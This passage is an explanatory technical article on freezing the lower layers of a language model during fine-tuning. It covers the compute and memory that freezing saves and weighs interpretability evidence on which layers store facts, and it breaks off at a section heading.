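# Freezing the lower layers of a language model during fine-tuning, and where the model stores facts

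## What layer freezing is and why the location of facts matters to it

Layer freezing is a way to fine-tune a neural network with less computation. Fine-tuning means training a network further, after its main training, on a smaller, more specific set of data. With freezing, the engineer keeps the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) of some layers fixed during fine-tuning and updates only the rest. In a language model, the fixed layers are usually those nearest the input, so only the last few layers are updated.

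People freeze the lower layers mainly to reduce the cost of fine-tuning. When the task depends on getting facts right, they often also argue that a language model stores its facts in the layers near the output, so training those layers should be enough. Whether this conclusion follows depends on how each part of the model processes a prompt.

### One prompt through the model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The paper uses a prompt nearly identical to "The Space Needle is in the city of", which GPT models reliably complete with "Seattle". Here the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is being in a city, and the object is Seattle.

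GPT models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced for translation. The original had two stacks of layers, an encoder for the source text and a decoder for the output. Most current language models keep a single stack, an arrangement usually called "decoder-only", and predict each piece of text from the pieces before it, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

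Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. At this point the vector for "Needle" is the same whether the text is about Seattle's Space Needle or sewing.

From here on, every token position has its own running vector, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is simply the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update like this, leaving out some rescaling steps:

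$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The layer's attention produces $a_i^{\ell}$, and its feed-forward block produces $m_i^{\ell}$.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how relevant each earlier position is, then adds in a weighted mixture of what those positions contain. A mask blocks later positions, so at "Needle" the model can use "The" and "Space" but not "city", while at "of" it can use the whole prompt.

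The feed-forward block (also called the MLP or FFN) processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector, a non-linear function suppresses weak signals, and a second matrix shrinks the result to the original size. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an idealised picture of how such a block could store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The first matrix would combine the signals for "Space" and "Needle" into one signal for the tower. If that signal were strong enough to pass the non-linear function, a large weight in the second matrix would add "in Seattle" to the residual stream. The fact would consist of that weight and the first-matrix weights that combine the two signals.

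After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, "of", by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Because the model computes its prediction from the vector at "of", anything it has recalled about the tower at "Needle" must first reach that position, and Geva and colleagues point out that only attention can carry it there. Recalling a fact therefore takes at least two steps, possibly at different depths: producing the information and moving it to the position where the model makes its prediction.

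### Which end is deep

Lower layers, also called early, bottom or shallow layers, are nearest the input. Deeper layers, also called late, upper or top layers, are nearest the output. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) uses "deeper" in this sense. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) associates "lower" layers with surface patterns in the text and "upper" layers more with meaning.

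The June 2024 version of *A Semantic-based Layer Freezing Approach to Efficient Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual meanings of "deeper" and "shallower". It describes freezing the "deeper" layers and training the "shallower" ones, but the method trains from a chosen layer through to the last one, so the "deeper" layers are those nearest the input. The wording makes sense if one counts from the output, where training corrections start before passing back through the network. A reader who assumed the usual meaning would freeze the wrong end of the model, so it is worth checking which end any freezing recipe trains.

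### What a frozen lower stack preserves

In an ordinary fine-tuning step, the model processes an example and the training program measures the error in its prediction. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards from the output to find how each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Freezing a layer means leaving its weights out of this adjustment. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, this takes one setting per group of weights. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* notes that the library then saves no intermediate results for a frozen base.

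*What Would Elsa Do?* (Lee, Tang and Lin, 2019) shows the standard pattern. They froze the embeddings and the first $N$ layers of BERT and RoBERTa, two earlier language models, and trained everything above. Layer $N$, the last frozen layer, is the cut-off layer. They measured performance on tasks such as judging sentiment or whether two sentences mean the same thing, so their results concern how many layers need training for a task and bear only indirectly on facts.

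Freezing from the bottom comes with an exact guarantee. For a model with $L$ layers and cut-off layer $c$, the computation splits in two:

$$h_c = F(\text{tokens};\, \theta_{\le c}), \qquad p = G(h_c;\, \theta_{>c})$$

The first function, $F$, covers the embeddings and layers 1 to $c$, with weights $\theta_{\le c}$. It produces $h_c$, the hidden states at the cut-off layer for all positions. The second function, $G$, covers the remaining layers and the output matrix, with weights $\theta_{>c}$, and produces the probabilities $p$. Fine-tuning changes only $\theta_{>c}$, so a given prompt produces the same hidden states at every layer up to $c$ as it did before. For example, take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". If one could read "Seattle" from the cut-off layer's hidden state at "Needle" before fine-tuning, one still can afterwards.

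This reasoning depends only on the layers running in order, so it applies equally to hybrid models such as Qwen3.5, in which three of every four layers use linear attention, which takes less compute.

The guarantee has two conditions that are easy to miss. First, the embeddings must not change. Some models use the same matrix for embeddings and output, so training the output matrix also changes the embeddings, and the guarantee fails from the first training step. Second, the input tokens must be the same. Once the fine-tuned model generates a word that the original would not have, that word becomes part of the input, and the hidden states at later positions also differ.

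The larger limitation is that the guarantee stops at the cut-off layer, and the trained layers above it can use an unchanged state differently. Suppose the original model gives "Seattle" a score of 8 and "Portland" a score of 6, and no other token comes close. Softmax then gives "Seattle" a probability of about 88%. If fine-tuning on text about Oregon shifts the scores to 7 and 7.5, that probability falls to about 38% and the model now prefers the wrong answer, although nothing below the cut-off has changed. The trained layers can also remove information. Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, and they found hints that some components do this.

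Fine-tuning can cause this sort of harm without teaching the model anything false. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) contrasts answering a factual question from a memorised fact with answering it by a general shortcut, which yields a plausible but incorrect answer. If fine-tuning reinforces the shortcut, it can override the memorised fact. In its experiments, fine-tuning on the better-known half of a set of facts beat fine-tuning on the lesser-known half by 7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 6% on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Freezing the lower layers does not rule this out, because the layers still being trained could learn the shortcut on their own.

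### The argument for freezing, in three premises

The case for training only the deeper layers of a model that has to get facts right runs as follows.

1. A language model stores its facts in its deeper layers.
2. Training those layers is therefore enough to obtain the factual behaviour one wants.
3. Skipping the other layers saves compute.

So, the argument concludes, one should freeze the lower layers and train the rest.

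The third premise is the safest. Freezing saves computation because backpropagation can stop at the cut-off layer, although the model still has to run every layer forwards to make a prediction. The saving is the same wherever the model stores facts, so it doesn't support the other two premises.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and researchers disagree about it. *DoLa* (2023) suggests that the higher layers add factual knowledge to a prediction, while Meng and colleagues hypothesise that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store it.

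Under Premise 2, where a fact is stored determines where training should happen. This inference is sound only for some purposes, and "factual behaviour" covers at least three purposes.

The first is answering in a new format. A model may already complete the Space Needle sentence correctly, but its owner wants it to answer "Where is the Space Needle?" with one word. The model has the fact and must learn when to produce it. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, prove for a simplified model that fine-tuning on questions and answers can teach it to produce facts from its original training in response to the question format, including facts that the fine-tuning data never repeat. The data must cover enough of the relations and phrasings in which the model first met its facts. The proof supports the view that this aim is realistic, but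 it doesn't show which layers to train, because a one-layer model has no lower and deeper layers to choose between.

The second aim is to preserve old facts, meaning those the model could state before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data may teach something unrelated, such as a polite tone or a legal writing style, and the aim is met if the model still answers "Seattle" afterwards.

The third is adding facts that first appear in the fine-tuning data, such as facts about a tower that opened after the original training data ended. The model has no stored answer to retrieve, so fine-tuning has to write one into the weights.

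The second and third aims can conflict. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that freezing the feed-forward blocks and training only attention reduced forgetting of old facts by suppressing the learning of new ones. The paper also tested training only parts of attention, and across all these settings, the less the model learned of the new facts, the less it forgot of the old. A model that retains old facts very well after a freezing run may therefore have learned very little. The experiment froze components by type, not by depth, so it does not settle where a cut-off layer should go. The conflict is avoidable, since a different method in the same paper, self-distillation, kept old facts equally stable while still letting the model learn the new ones.

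### Why the location matters

With the aims apart, premise 1 turns out to have opposite consequences for two of them.

If the deeper layers hold the facts, then training those layers changes the right weights for adding new facts. But every update also risks disturbing the old facts, which are stored in the same weights. Freezing the lower layers does not protect those facts. Someone who only wanted to preserve old facts would have reason to freeze the deeper layers instead.

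Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw that conclusion in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*. They argue that deep layers contain stable, consolidated knowledge, so they freeze the deeper half of the model and train the lower half. They tested this rule by continuing the general training of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on Chinese text. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the average score was 29.4% after training the lower half, 26.6% after training all layers, and 25.4% after training the deeper half. Random guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so all three models could barely do the test, and the differences between them are weak evidence for the rule. Still, the paper's reasoning shows that a premise very close to premise 1 can lead to freezing the layers that would be trained under the common argument.

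Now suppose premise 1 is false and the model stores its facts below the cut-off layer. Freezing then protects the stored facts completely, though training could still disrupt how the unfrozen layers retrieve them. If the goal is to preserve old facts, this is a stronger reason to freeze the lower layers than premise 1. Teaching a new format would also be easier, since the unfrozen layers would only need to learn a new use for information that already reaches them. New facts would be harder to teach because training could not store them where the model normally keeps its facts. The unfrozen layers might memorise them anyway, perhaps in a form that works for the exact wording of the training examples but fails on a paraphrase, or they might hardly learn them at all.

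The facts may also have no single location. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* notes that some studies place them in the middle layers and others in the final ones, while attempts to edit facts suggest that the information may be spread across layers. If so, freezing the layers below a cut-off would fix some of the weights that store a fact and leave others open to change.

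## Calculating the compute and memory that freezing saves

We can calculate the compute that freezing saves by counting the arithmetic operations in one training step. Nearly all of them are in matrix multiplications, each of which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per token, or 2 operations. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the operations for one weight matrix $W$ that turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $y$. A bar over a symbol marks its gradient, which measures how a small change in each number would change the error.

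| Step | Calculation | Operations per weight and token |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | $y = Wx$ | 2 |
| Gradient passed down to the layer below | $\bar{x} = W^{\top}\bar{y}$ | 2 |
| Gradient for the weights themselves | $\bar{W} = \bar{y}x^{\top}$ | 2 |

Full training therefore costs 6 operations per weight and token. If everything up to the cut-off layer is frozen, those layers need only the forward pass, while the trained layers above still need all 6 operations. When the trained layers hold a fraction $t$ of the weights, the cost relative to full training is

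$$\frac{2 + 4t}{6}$$

Training only the last quarter of the layers ($t = 1/4$) takes half the compute of training all of them, and training the last half takes two thirds. Training fewer layers can't reduce the compute below one third, because the forward pass alone takes that much.

Timings of BERT-base, which has 12 layers, agree well with the formula. In *AutoFreeze*, Liu, Agarwal and Venkataraman (2021) found that freezing the first 9 layers made fine-tuning 1.9 to 2.1 times as fast on three tasks, where the formula predicts 2. Freezing all 12 layers and training only the small classifier on top made it 2.7 to 3.1 times as fast, where the predicted limit is 3.

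Some published figures for savings count only backpropagation. Gu and colleagues report a saving of about 48% when they train roughly the last half of the layers, but this excludes the forward pass. Backpropagation accounts for 4 of the 6 operations, so the compute saving for the whole step is about 32%.

The formula also changes if a run discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them during backpropagation. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) counts 8 operations per weight and token for such full training. Frozen lower layers need no recomputation, so the compute relative to full training becomes $(2 + 6t)/8$. Training the last quarter of the layers then takes 44% of the compute of full training, and the minimum falls to one quarter.

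### Why the position of the trained layers matters

Backpropagation has to pass through every layer above a trained one, frozen or not. Let $d$ be the fraction of the weights between the bottom of the lowest trained layer and the output. The general cost is then

$$\frac{2 + 2d + 2t}{6}$$

For the last quarter of the layers, $d$ and $t$ are both 1/4, so training takes half the compute of full fine-tuning, as before. For the first quarter, $t$ is still 1/4 but $d$ is 1, so the fraction is $(4 + 2t)/6$, or 75%. Training the first quarter takes 50% more compute than training the last quarter, although the number of trained weights is the same.

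Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *SmartFRZ* that a frozen layer always avoids computing its own weight gradient, which is 2 of its 6 operations. It avoids the other 2 backward operations only if every layer below it is frozen too. Liu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that freezing layers 3 and 4 while still training layers 1 and 2 gives no speed-up at all.

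LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune with fewer resources, has the same limit. It freezes all the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. With LoRA on every layer, $t$ is close to zero but $d$ is 1, so training takes about two thirds of the compute of full training. The added matrices raise this only slightly, to 67.4% at rank 16 (a measure of their size) on a matrix 4,096 wide. Putting LoRA on only the last quarter of the layers lowers $d$ to 1/4 and the compute to about 42%.

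Long prompts widen the gap between these options. Attention takes more compute to compare tokens as the text grows, but these comparisons involve no weights. In *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024) show that, for a GPT-3-style layer, the comparisons add compute to the forward pass and twice as much to the gradient passed down, but none to the weight gradient. For a layer 4,096 wide and a text of 32,768 tokens, their formulas put LoRA on every layer at 86% of the compute of full training and training the first quarter of the layers at 89%. Training the last quarter still takes 50%, because the two backward calculations together still take exactly twice the compute of the forward pass.

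### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

Freezing saves memory mainly because the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, keeps several extra numbers for each trained weight. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing training memory, gives the standard count for the Adam optimizer with mixed precision, where most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers but the updates use 32-bit ones. Each trained weight takes 16 bytes:

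- 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for Adam's two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count. A frozen weight needs only its own 2 bytes.

Llama-3 8B, for example, has 8.03 billion weights. Gu and colleagues list its dimensions as 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256. The embedding and output matrices therefore hold about 0.525 billion weights each (4,096 × 128,256). That leaves 6.98 billion for the 32 layers, or 0.218 billion per layer, so the last 8 layers hold about 1.745 billion.

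$$\text{Full training: } 8.03 \times 16 \approx 128.5 \text{ GB}$$

$$\text{Last 8 layers: } 1.745 \times 16 + 6.285 \times 2 \approx 40.5 \text{ GB}$$

A single 80 GB GPU has enough memory for the second figure but not the first. Both figures use decimal gigabytes and assume one copy of the model that isn't split across GPUs. The second also assumes that the optimizer stores no state for the frozen weights, and that the embeddings and output matrix are frozen along with the first 24 layers.

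The output matrix is easy to overlook, since it comes after the last layer and many people would train it with the final layers. Doing so adds 7.4 GB, for a total of about 48 GB. It also affects the compute. Even a frozen output matrix has to pass gradients down, so including it raises the cost of training the last 8 layers from 50% to 51% of full training. Training it as well raises the cost to 53.5%. (The embeddings do not enter this count, because looking up a vector takes no multiplication.)

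The table below compares the options using the formula for the layers alone. The LoRA rows assume rank 16 on every weight matrix in the chosen layers, which adds about 44 million weights, scaled down from Thinking Machines' count for rank 256.

| What is trained | Compute per step | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 128.5 GB |
| Last 8 layers | 50% | 40.5 GB |
| First 8 layers | 75% | 40.5 GB |
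| LoRA on all 32 layers | about 67% | about 17 GB |
| LoRA on the last 8 layers | about 42% | about 16 GB |

LoRA is therefore a better choice than training whole layers when memory is limited. Freezing all the layers below a high cut-off helps more when compute is limited, and the two methods can be combined.

These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results kept for backpropagation. Qi and colleagues estimate that activations take $sb(34h + 5as)$ bytes per layer, where $s$ is the number of tokens per example, $b$ the number of examples, $h$ the width and $a$ the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation). Their formula describes a GPT-3-style layer, so it is only a rough guide for Llama. With 8 examples of 512 tokens and 32 heads, it gives about 29 GB for training all 32 layers and about 7 GB for training only the last 8, since the frozen layers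 below store no activations. If one trained the first 8 layers instead, the 24 frozen layers above would still need to store some activations so that gradients could pass through them.

### Storing the frozen layers' outputs

The floor of one third assumes that the frozen layers process every example again in each epoch, meaning each pass through the training data. They produce the same hidden states every time, so the program can run them once, store the output of the cut-off layer and start later epochs from there. A cached epoch costs only $t$ of a full one: 25% instead of 50% when training the last quarter. The first epoch still has to run the frozen layers to fill the cache, so over $E$ epochs the average cost is

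$$t + \frac{1 - t}{3E}$$

For $t = 1/4$ and three epochs, this comes to one third. With a single epoch, caching saves nothing.

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, timed this on Llama-3.1-8B with one H200 GPU. They compared LoRA on all 32 layers with LoRA on about a third of the layers, all from the deeper half. Using fewer layers made each step 1.41 times as fast without a cache (the formulas predict 1.33) and 1.93 times as fast with one (predicted 2). Three epochs, including the time to build the cache, were 1.72 times as fast (predicted 1.71). The step without a cache was faster than predicted because leaving out some of the LoRA matrices also saves a little time. When the selected layers included the first layer, this was the only saving, and a step was just 1.08 times as fast.

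Caching requires extra storage because the cache holds one vector for every token of every example. At a width of 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, an example of 512 tokens takes 4.2 MB, and 10,000 such examples take 42 GB. The token IDs for the same text would take about 20 MB. Zuo and colleagues kept the cache in the computer's main memory and sent it to the GPU one batch at a time.

Reading the cache must also be faster than recomputing its contents. Liu and colleagues found that reading a batch of 6 examples from a solid-state drive took 25 milliseconds, while running one BERT layer forwards took 11 milliseconds. Caching therefore saved time once at least 3 layers were frozen.

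Caching requires the inputs to be identical in every epoch and the frozen layers not to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The need for identical inputs is a serious obstacle for image models, whose training usually crops or flips the pictures differently each time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training*, found that caching without such changes made image models significantly less accurate. They also calculated that the outputs of an early block of ResNet50, an image model, take up 21 times as much space as the original images. Compression solved the storage problem, but decompressing the data slowed training slightly. Caching suits text fine-tuning better, because it rarely alters its examples. However, some programs pack several short examples into one sequence and regroup them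 each epoch. If tokens can attend across examples, regrouping changes the hidden states and invalidates the cache.

### Choosing the layers during training

A fixed cut-off layer must be chosen before training starts. AutoFreeze and SmartFRZ instead select layers to freeze as training proceeds, on the principle that a layer can stop training once it has converged.

AutoFreeze grew out of an observation about BERT. Liu and colleagues compared each layer during fine-tuning with the same layer at the end, and found that the lower layers came close to their final state first, some of them within one epoch. A live run has no finished model to compare with, so AutoFreeze relies on gradients:

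1. Training begins with every layer unfrozen. Five times per epoch, the program adds up each layer's gradients since the last check and measures the overall size (the norm) of the total, $\lVert\Delta_T\rVert$.
2. For each layer, it calculates how much this size has changed since the previous check:

$$\eta = \frac{\bigl|\,\lVert\Delta_{T-1}\rVert - \lVert\Delta_T\rVert\,\bigr|}{\lVert\Delta_{T-1}\rVert}$$

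3. Starting with the lowest unfrozen layer, it freezes each layer whose $\eta$ is below the median of the layers still training. It stops at the first layer that fails, so the frozen layers always form an unbroken stack from the bottom.
4. Frozen layers stay frozen, and the program caches their outputs if reading them back is faster than recomputing them.

This is a loose test of whether a layer has settled. About half the layers are always below the median, so the program can freeze some even when none has finished learning. A layer with large but steady gradients also passes.

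On a single GPU, AutoFreeze made fine-tuning BERT 1.55 to 2.05 times as fast by freezing alone, and caching raised the best result to 2.55. For a set of 650,000 Yelp reviews, the time fell from 52.5 hours to 27 with freezing and to 24.6 with caching added. Average accuracy across the main tests fell by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. On MRPC, a small set of sentence pairs, training was only 1.18 times as fast, and accuracy fell from 87.0% to 86.3%. With 64 GPUs, AutoFreeze reached a speed-up of 4.38 on one task. This exceeds the limit of 3 because AutoFreeze used the freed memory for larger batches, so the GPUs exchanged gradients less often.

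SmartFRZ replaces the gradient test with a small neural network that predicts when a layer is ready to freeze. To create its training data, Li and colleagues trained an image model to completion, then trained it again from the same starting point. During the second run, they repeatedly measured how similar each layer's outputs were to those of the finished model. Once a layer's similarity stopped changing, they labelled its weight history as ready to freeze.

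In a new run, the program regularly records 1,024 randomly chosen weights from each layer. The predictor takes up to 30 of these records and combines them using attention, so that records from moments when training briefly went in a poor direction can count less. It then produces one score for freezing the layer and another for continuing to train it, and the program takes the action with the higher score. Layers can freeze in any order, but freezing a layer above one that is still training saves only the frozen layer's weight gradient.

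On MRPC, fine-tuning BERT took 316 seconds with full training, 266 with AutoFreeze and 215 with SmartFRZ. SmartFRZ's accuracy was 86.8%, against 86.5% for full training. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the two freezing methods took 423 and 431 seconds, against 723 for full training, and SmartFRZ matched the full-training score. Part of SmartFRZ's advantage comes from lower overhead. On image models, Li and colleagues found that calculating gradient norms took 3% to 20% of AutoFreeze's total training time. BERT-base has only about 110 million weights, so these timings are a poor basis for estimating savings on a current language model.

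### Why measured gains fall short of the formula

Zuo and colleagues got their close match because conditions were favourable: one GPU, short texts of fixed length and a fairly large model. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model they timed, cached epochs were only 1.46 times as fast as LoRA on every layer, although the formula again gives 2. One likely reason is that the output matrix, which holds more than a quarter of that model's weights, has to be applied at every step whichever layers are frozen. Fixed overhead, such as starting calculations on the GPU, also takes up a larger share of each step in small models.

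Splitting a model across several GPUs can waste much more of the saving. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. GPUs often wait for one another, and freezing layers on a GPU that would have been waiting anyway saves no time.

In *TimelyFreeze*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this effect while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B to follow instructions. Under one common pipeline schedule, AutoFreeze froze 77% of the weights on average, but the run processed only 21% more tokens per second. Freezing that share from the bottom should roughly double the speed. Even if gradients still had to pass through all the frozen layers, the formula would give a gain of 34%.

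TimelyFreeze chooses what to freeze based on the schedule. It first times every GPU with nothing frozen and then with everything frozen. From these timings, it calculates how much to freeze on each GPU to finish a batch as early as possible without freezing more than necessary. In the best case for the 8B model, it processed 40% more tokens per second with only 34% of the weights frozen. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 54.8%, compared with 54.6% without freezing. Freezing so few weights can speed up training this much because time saved on the slowest GPU shortens the step for all of them.

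These figures describe the speed of each step, but a run with frozen layers may need more steps to reach the same result. Cho and colleagues calculate the relative total time by dividing the relative time per step by the relative progress per step. If freezing halves the time per step but each step makes only two thirds as much progress, the run takes 75% of the original time. If progress per step also halves, freezing saves no time.

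## Weighing the evidence that facts are stored in deeper layers

Most of the evidence that language models store facts in their deeper layers comes from studies of feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a typical transformer. These studies try to trace an answer such as "Seattle" to particular neurons, which are single entries in the expanded vector inside a block.

### Feed-forward blocks as key-value memories

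*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* compares a feed-forward block to a lookup table. Leaving out some constants, the block computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the block's input vector and $f$ is the non-linear function. Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key, and the matching row $v_i$ of the second matrix is its value. The better the input matches a key, the more of that key's value the block adds to the residual stream. In the idealised block for the Space Needle, the key would match the combined signal for the tower, and the value would add "in Seattle".

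This formula applies at every depth, so the case for the deeper layers rests on what the keys respond to. The paper sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, the researchers collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly in the wording. One key in layer 1, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more of the patterns concerned meaning. A key in layer 16 responded to passages that were about television shows but had no obvious wording in common.

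The values also became easier to interpret in deeper layers. Multiplying a value by the output matrix shows which token it favours most. In layers 1 to 10, this token almost never matched the next word in the text that most activated the value's key. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Some neurons in the deeper layers therefore link a recognisable context directly to a likely next word, which is roughly what storing a fact would require.

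However, "television shows" is a topic, and the experiment did not test individual facts. Later papers have cited it for opposite conclusions. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) says it agrees with their finding that fact-related neurons are mostly in the topmost layers. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites it as evidence that facts are stored in the lower and middle layers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula but presents knowledge retrieval as only one interpretation of what the block does.

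### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai and colleagues looked for individual facts. They gave BERT-base sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and measured how much each neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin". Their method, integrated gradients, raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on the answer along the way:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

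Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is set to a fraction $\alpha$ of that value. They approximated the integral in 20 steps. For a single neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how far the probability would fall if one switched the neuron off. The score therefore measures the neuron's effect on the output.

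To find the neurons for a fact, they followed three steps:

1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different words.
2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score at least 20% as high as the top one.
3. Keep only the neurons that most of the prompts share, since the others may respond to the wording.

This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, most of them in the topmost layers. The researchers adjusted the third step until the average fell between two and five, so the number itself means little.

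Setting the neurons' activation to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, so an answer with a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%. Doubling their activation raised the probability by 31%. For comparison, zeroing neurons chosen only because they were highly active lowered the probability by 1.5%.

The neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. This is the paper's best evidence that the neurons are related to particular facts. Editing was less successful. When Dai and colleagues altered about four neurons to replace one fact with another, the new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons.

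### Important neurons in GPT-2 and Llama

BERT fills in blanks using the text on both sides, which decoder-only models cannot do. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) studied two decoder-only models, GPT2-large and Llama-7B. They used questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, and kept only those where the model ranked the right answer in its top ten predictions.

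They scored each component by how much its output $v$ raises the log probability of the answer $w$ when added to the residual stream $h$:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

To get these probabilities, they multiplied the vector by the output matrix straight away, as if the model ended at that point.

For every kind of answer, the ten highest-scoring layers were all deep. (The ranking treats each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks as separate entries.) Counting from 0, they were between layers 19 and 33 of GPT2-large, which has 36 layers, and between layers 16 and 31 of Llama-7B, which has 32. Yu and Ananiadou then set the top 200 attention neurons and the top 100 feed-forward neurons for each question to zero. The probability of the correct answer fell by more than 99% in both models, while zeroing the same number of random neurons changed it by less than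 1%.

This is the strongest support for the claim in models that predict the next token. But "deep" here means the upper half of Llama-7B, a much larger region than the final layers that people usually train. Only two of the ten highest-scoring entries for capitals are in the last eight layers, so training just those layers would leave the other eight entries frozen. For numbers, eight of the ten are in the last eight layers.

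### When the answer becomes readable

Another method, called the logit lens, applies the output matrix to the residual stream after any layer to see which token scores highest. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* used it on the 16-layer model. In about a third of cases, the top token in the bottom few layers already matched the final prediction. This share grew rapidly from layer 10 onwards.

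Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, found a similar pattern in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. The accuracy of the leading token rose by about 1–2% per layer at first, then by 5–6% per layer in layers 7 to 9, counting from 0. Both studies used ordinary text, so their figures include easy words such as "the" as well as factual answers.

A low score in the early layers could mean only that the output matrix can't decode them. The key-value paper raises this possibility, since lower layers may represent information in a different form. A variant called the tuned lens addresses this by training a small translation step for each layer. Balogh found the same phases with both methods, so the late rise is probably not just caused by the read-out method.

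Even a perfect read-out shows only the layer at which the answer reaches the final position. In the Space Needle prompt, the model may have produced "Seattle" at the token "Needle" many layers before the answer reached the final token, "of".

### Where an answer is expressed and where it is stored

All this evidence relies on inferring where a fact is stored from which parts of the model affect its output. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), which proposes a method for editing facts, makes this inference explicitly. It finds the neurons that contribute most to the current output and treats them as the ones that store the fact.

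A layer's effect on the answer doesn't prove that the layer stores the fact. Suppose a feed-forward block in layer 10 produces "in Seattle" at the token "Needle". Attention in layer 20 copies this information to the later token "of", and a feed-forward block in layer 28 strengthens it. All three layers affect the answer, but the fact is stored in layer 10.

Yu and Ananiadou's score measures what each layer adds directly to the prediction at "of", so it would be high for layers 20 and 28 but would miss layer 10. Integrated gradients can in principle detect a neuron that affects the prediction through later layers. But Dai and colleagues scored only the neurons at the blank, so they would have missed anything stored at the subject. So neither study can rule out that the fact is stored lower down.

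Yu and Ananiadou's own follow-up shows that the lower layers matter. They call the neurons that directly raise the answer's probability "value neurons". To look for the "query neurons" that activate these, they compared the outputs of other neurons with the value neurons' keys. The deep feed-forward value neurons depended mainly on attention in the middle and deep layers, and the attention neurons depended mainly on feed-forward neurons in the shallow and middle layers.

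Removing 1,000 of these shallower neurons for each question cut the probability of the answer by about 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. Producing the answer therefore depends on the lower part of the network almost as much as the upper part. Removing neurons can't show which part holds the fact, because removing any necessary step disrupts the answer, whether or not that step stores the fact.

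In the ranking, the highest-scoring entry for languages, capitals and countries was an attention layer in both models. These layers may simply have copied the answer from an earlier position rather than stored it. Yu and Ananiadou conclude instead that attention layers also store knowledge.

The result also depends on whether the score uses probability or log probability. Suppose one layer raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.01% to 1%, and a later layer raises it from 1% to 50%. In log probability, the gains are 4.6 and 3.9, so the earlier layer gets slightly more credit. In plain probability, the later layer gets about 50 times as much. Yu and Ananiadou saw this effect in Llama-7B, where important neurons appeared from layer 17 upwards with the log score but only from layer 23 with the plain score. Someone using the plain score would therefore conclude that the same model stores facts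 closer to the output.

### Grammar and control neurons

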